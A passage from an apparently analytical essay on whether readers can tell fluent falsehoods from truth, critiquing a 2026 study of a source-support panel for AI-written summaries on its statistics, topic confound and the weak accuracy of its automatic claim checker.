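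Learning to distrust fluent prose would be the wrong lesson for most readers. Unkelbach's participants learned a rule that was correct in their training, where statements that were easy to process were false. In the Bayes example, well-written posts are still accurate slightly more than half the time, so readers who distrusted them would reject many true claims. Training should instead teach readers that fluency is uninformative. Readers could judge true and false claims, each in a smooth or a clumsy version, and be told the right answer after each one. If the training worked, they would later be better at telling true claims from false ones and would no longer be more likely to believe the smooth versions.

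Any such training requires someone who already knows the answers. Participants in these experiments received immediate and correct feedback, which ordinary readers almost never get. Without regular feedback, readers may go back to trusting text because it is easy to read, since much of what they read outside the laboratory is still both easy and true.

### Showing where claims come from

Instead of changing how readers respond to style, a website could give them something better to judge by. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, tested a panel beside the text that shows how many of its claims have support and lists the sources. In their experiment, 81 people each read three short summaries, one about silk, one about matcha tea and one about quantum computing. One summary had no signal, one had a "Made with AI" banner and one had the panel. The false summaries contained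 inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China, in the same scholarly style as the true ones. Participants rated how factual each summary was from 0 to 10:

| Signal | False summaries | True summaries | True minus false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
| Source panel | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 |

With no signal, readers rated the false summaries 0.50 points higher than the true ones, but the difference was not significant (p = .43). Zhang and colleagues say this confirms a "Fluency Trap", in which readers can't tell fluent falsehoods from truth. But the result is too imprecise to show that readers believed both equally. The gap and p-value imply a standard error of about 0.63, and so a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.50 ± 1.24. Readers in general might therefore rate such falsehoods anywhere from 0.7 points lower than truths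 to 1.7 points higher.

To show that two ratings are practically equal, researchers first choose the largest difference they would consider negligible, say half a point, and then check that the whole interval falls within that limit. This interval is far too wide. Even if the observed gap had been zero, narrowing the interval to half a point either side would have taken about six times as many ratings.

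The topics also differed. With no signal, both false summaries were about silk or matcha and the only true one was about quantum computing, while with the banner, both true summaries were about silk or matcha and the only false one was about quantum computing. Readers might rate a true summary 0.58 points higher than a false one on the same topic, but rate anything about quantum computing 1.08 points lower. The gap between true and false summaries would then be 0.58 − 1.08 = −0.50 with no signal and 0.58 + 1.08 = 1.66 with the banner, exactly as observed, even if the banner had no effect. This is only one possible explanation, but it means the choice of topics may have hidden some ability to recognise the truth.

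The experiment also does not show that fluency made the falsehoods believable, because every summary was fluent. One participant said the texts seemed "believable and well written", but readers with no expert knowledge of silk or quantum computing might have been just as unsure about clumsily written versions.

The source panel's effect is much too large for the topics to explain. Under the assumptions above, the topics would produce a gap of only 0.04 points with the panel, but the actual gap was 4.15. However, the researchers set the panel by hand to show full support for true summaries and none for false ones, so it was always right and participants only had to believe it. The experiment shows how well a perfect panel would work, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

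Their automatic version splits a text into claims, searches the web for each one and gives more weight to reputable sites. It also asks the model the same question five times and lowers the score if the answers contradict each other. In a test on 200 machine-written answers, 41 of them false, an accurate answer had about a 53.5% chance of scoring higher than a false one, compared with 50% for guessing. Scoring by the amount of web support alone did slightly worse than guessing, since many pages repeat popular misconceptions too.

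A panel that gave high scores to false and true text alike would be no more informative than good writing in the Bayes example. It could also do more harm, because readers in the experiment put much more weight on the panel than on anything in the prose. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested what happens when the panel is wrong. A panel that links to its sources at least lets a doubtful reader check whether they support the claim.
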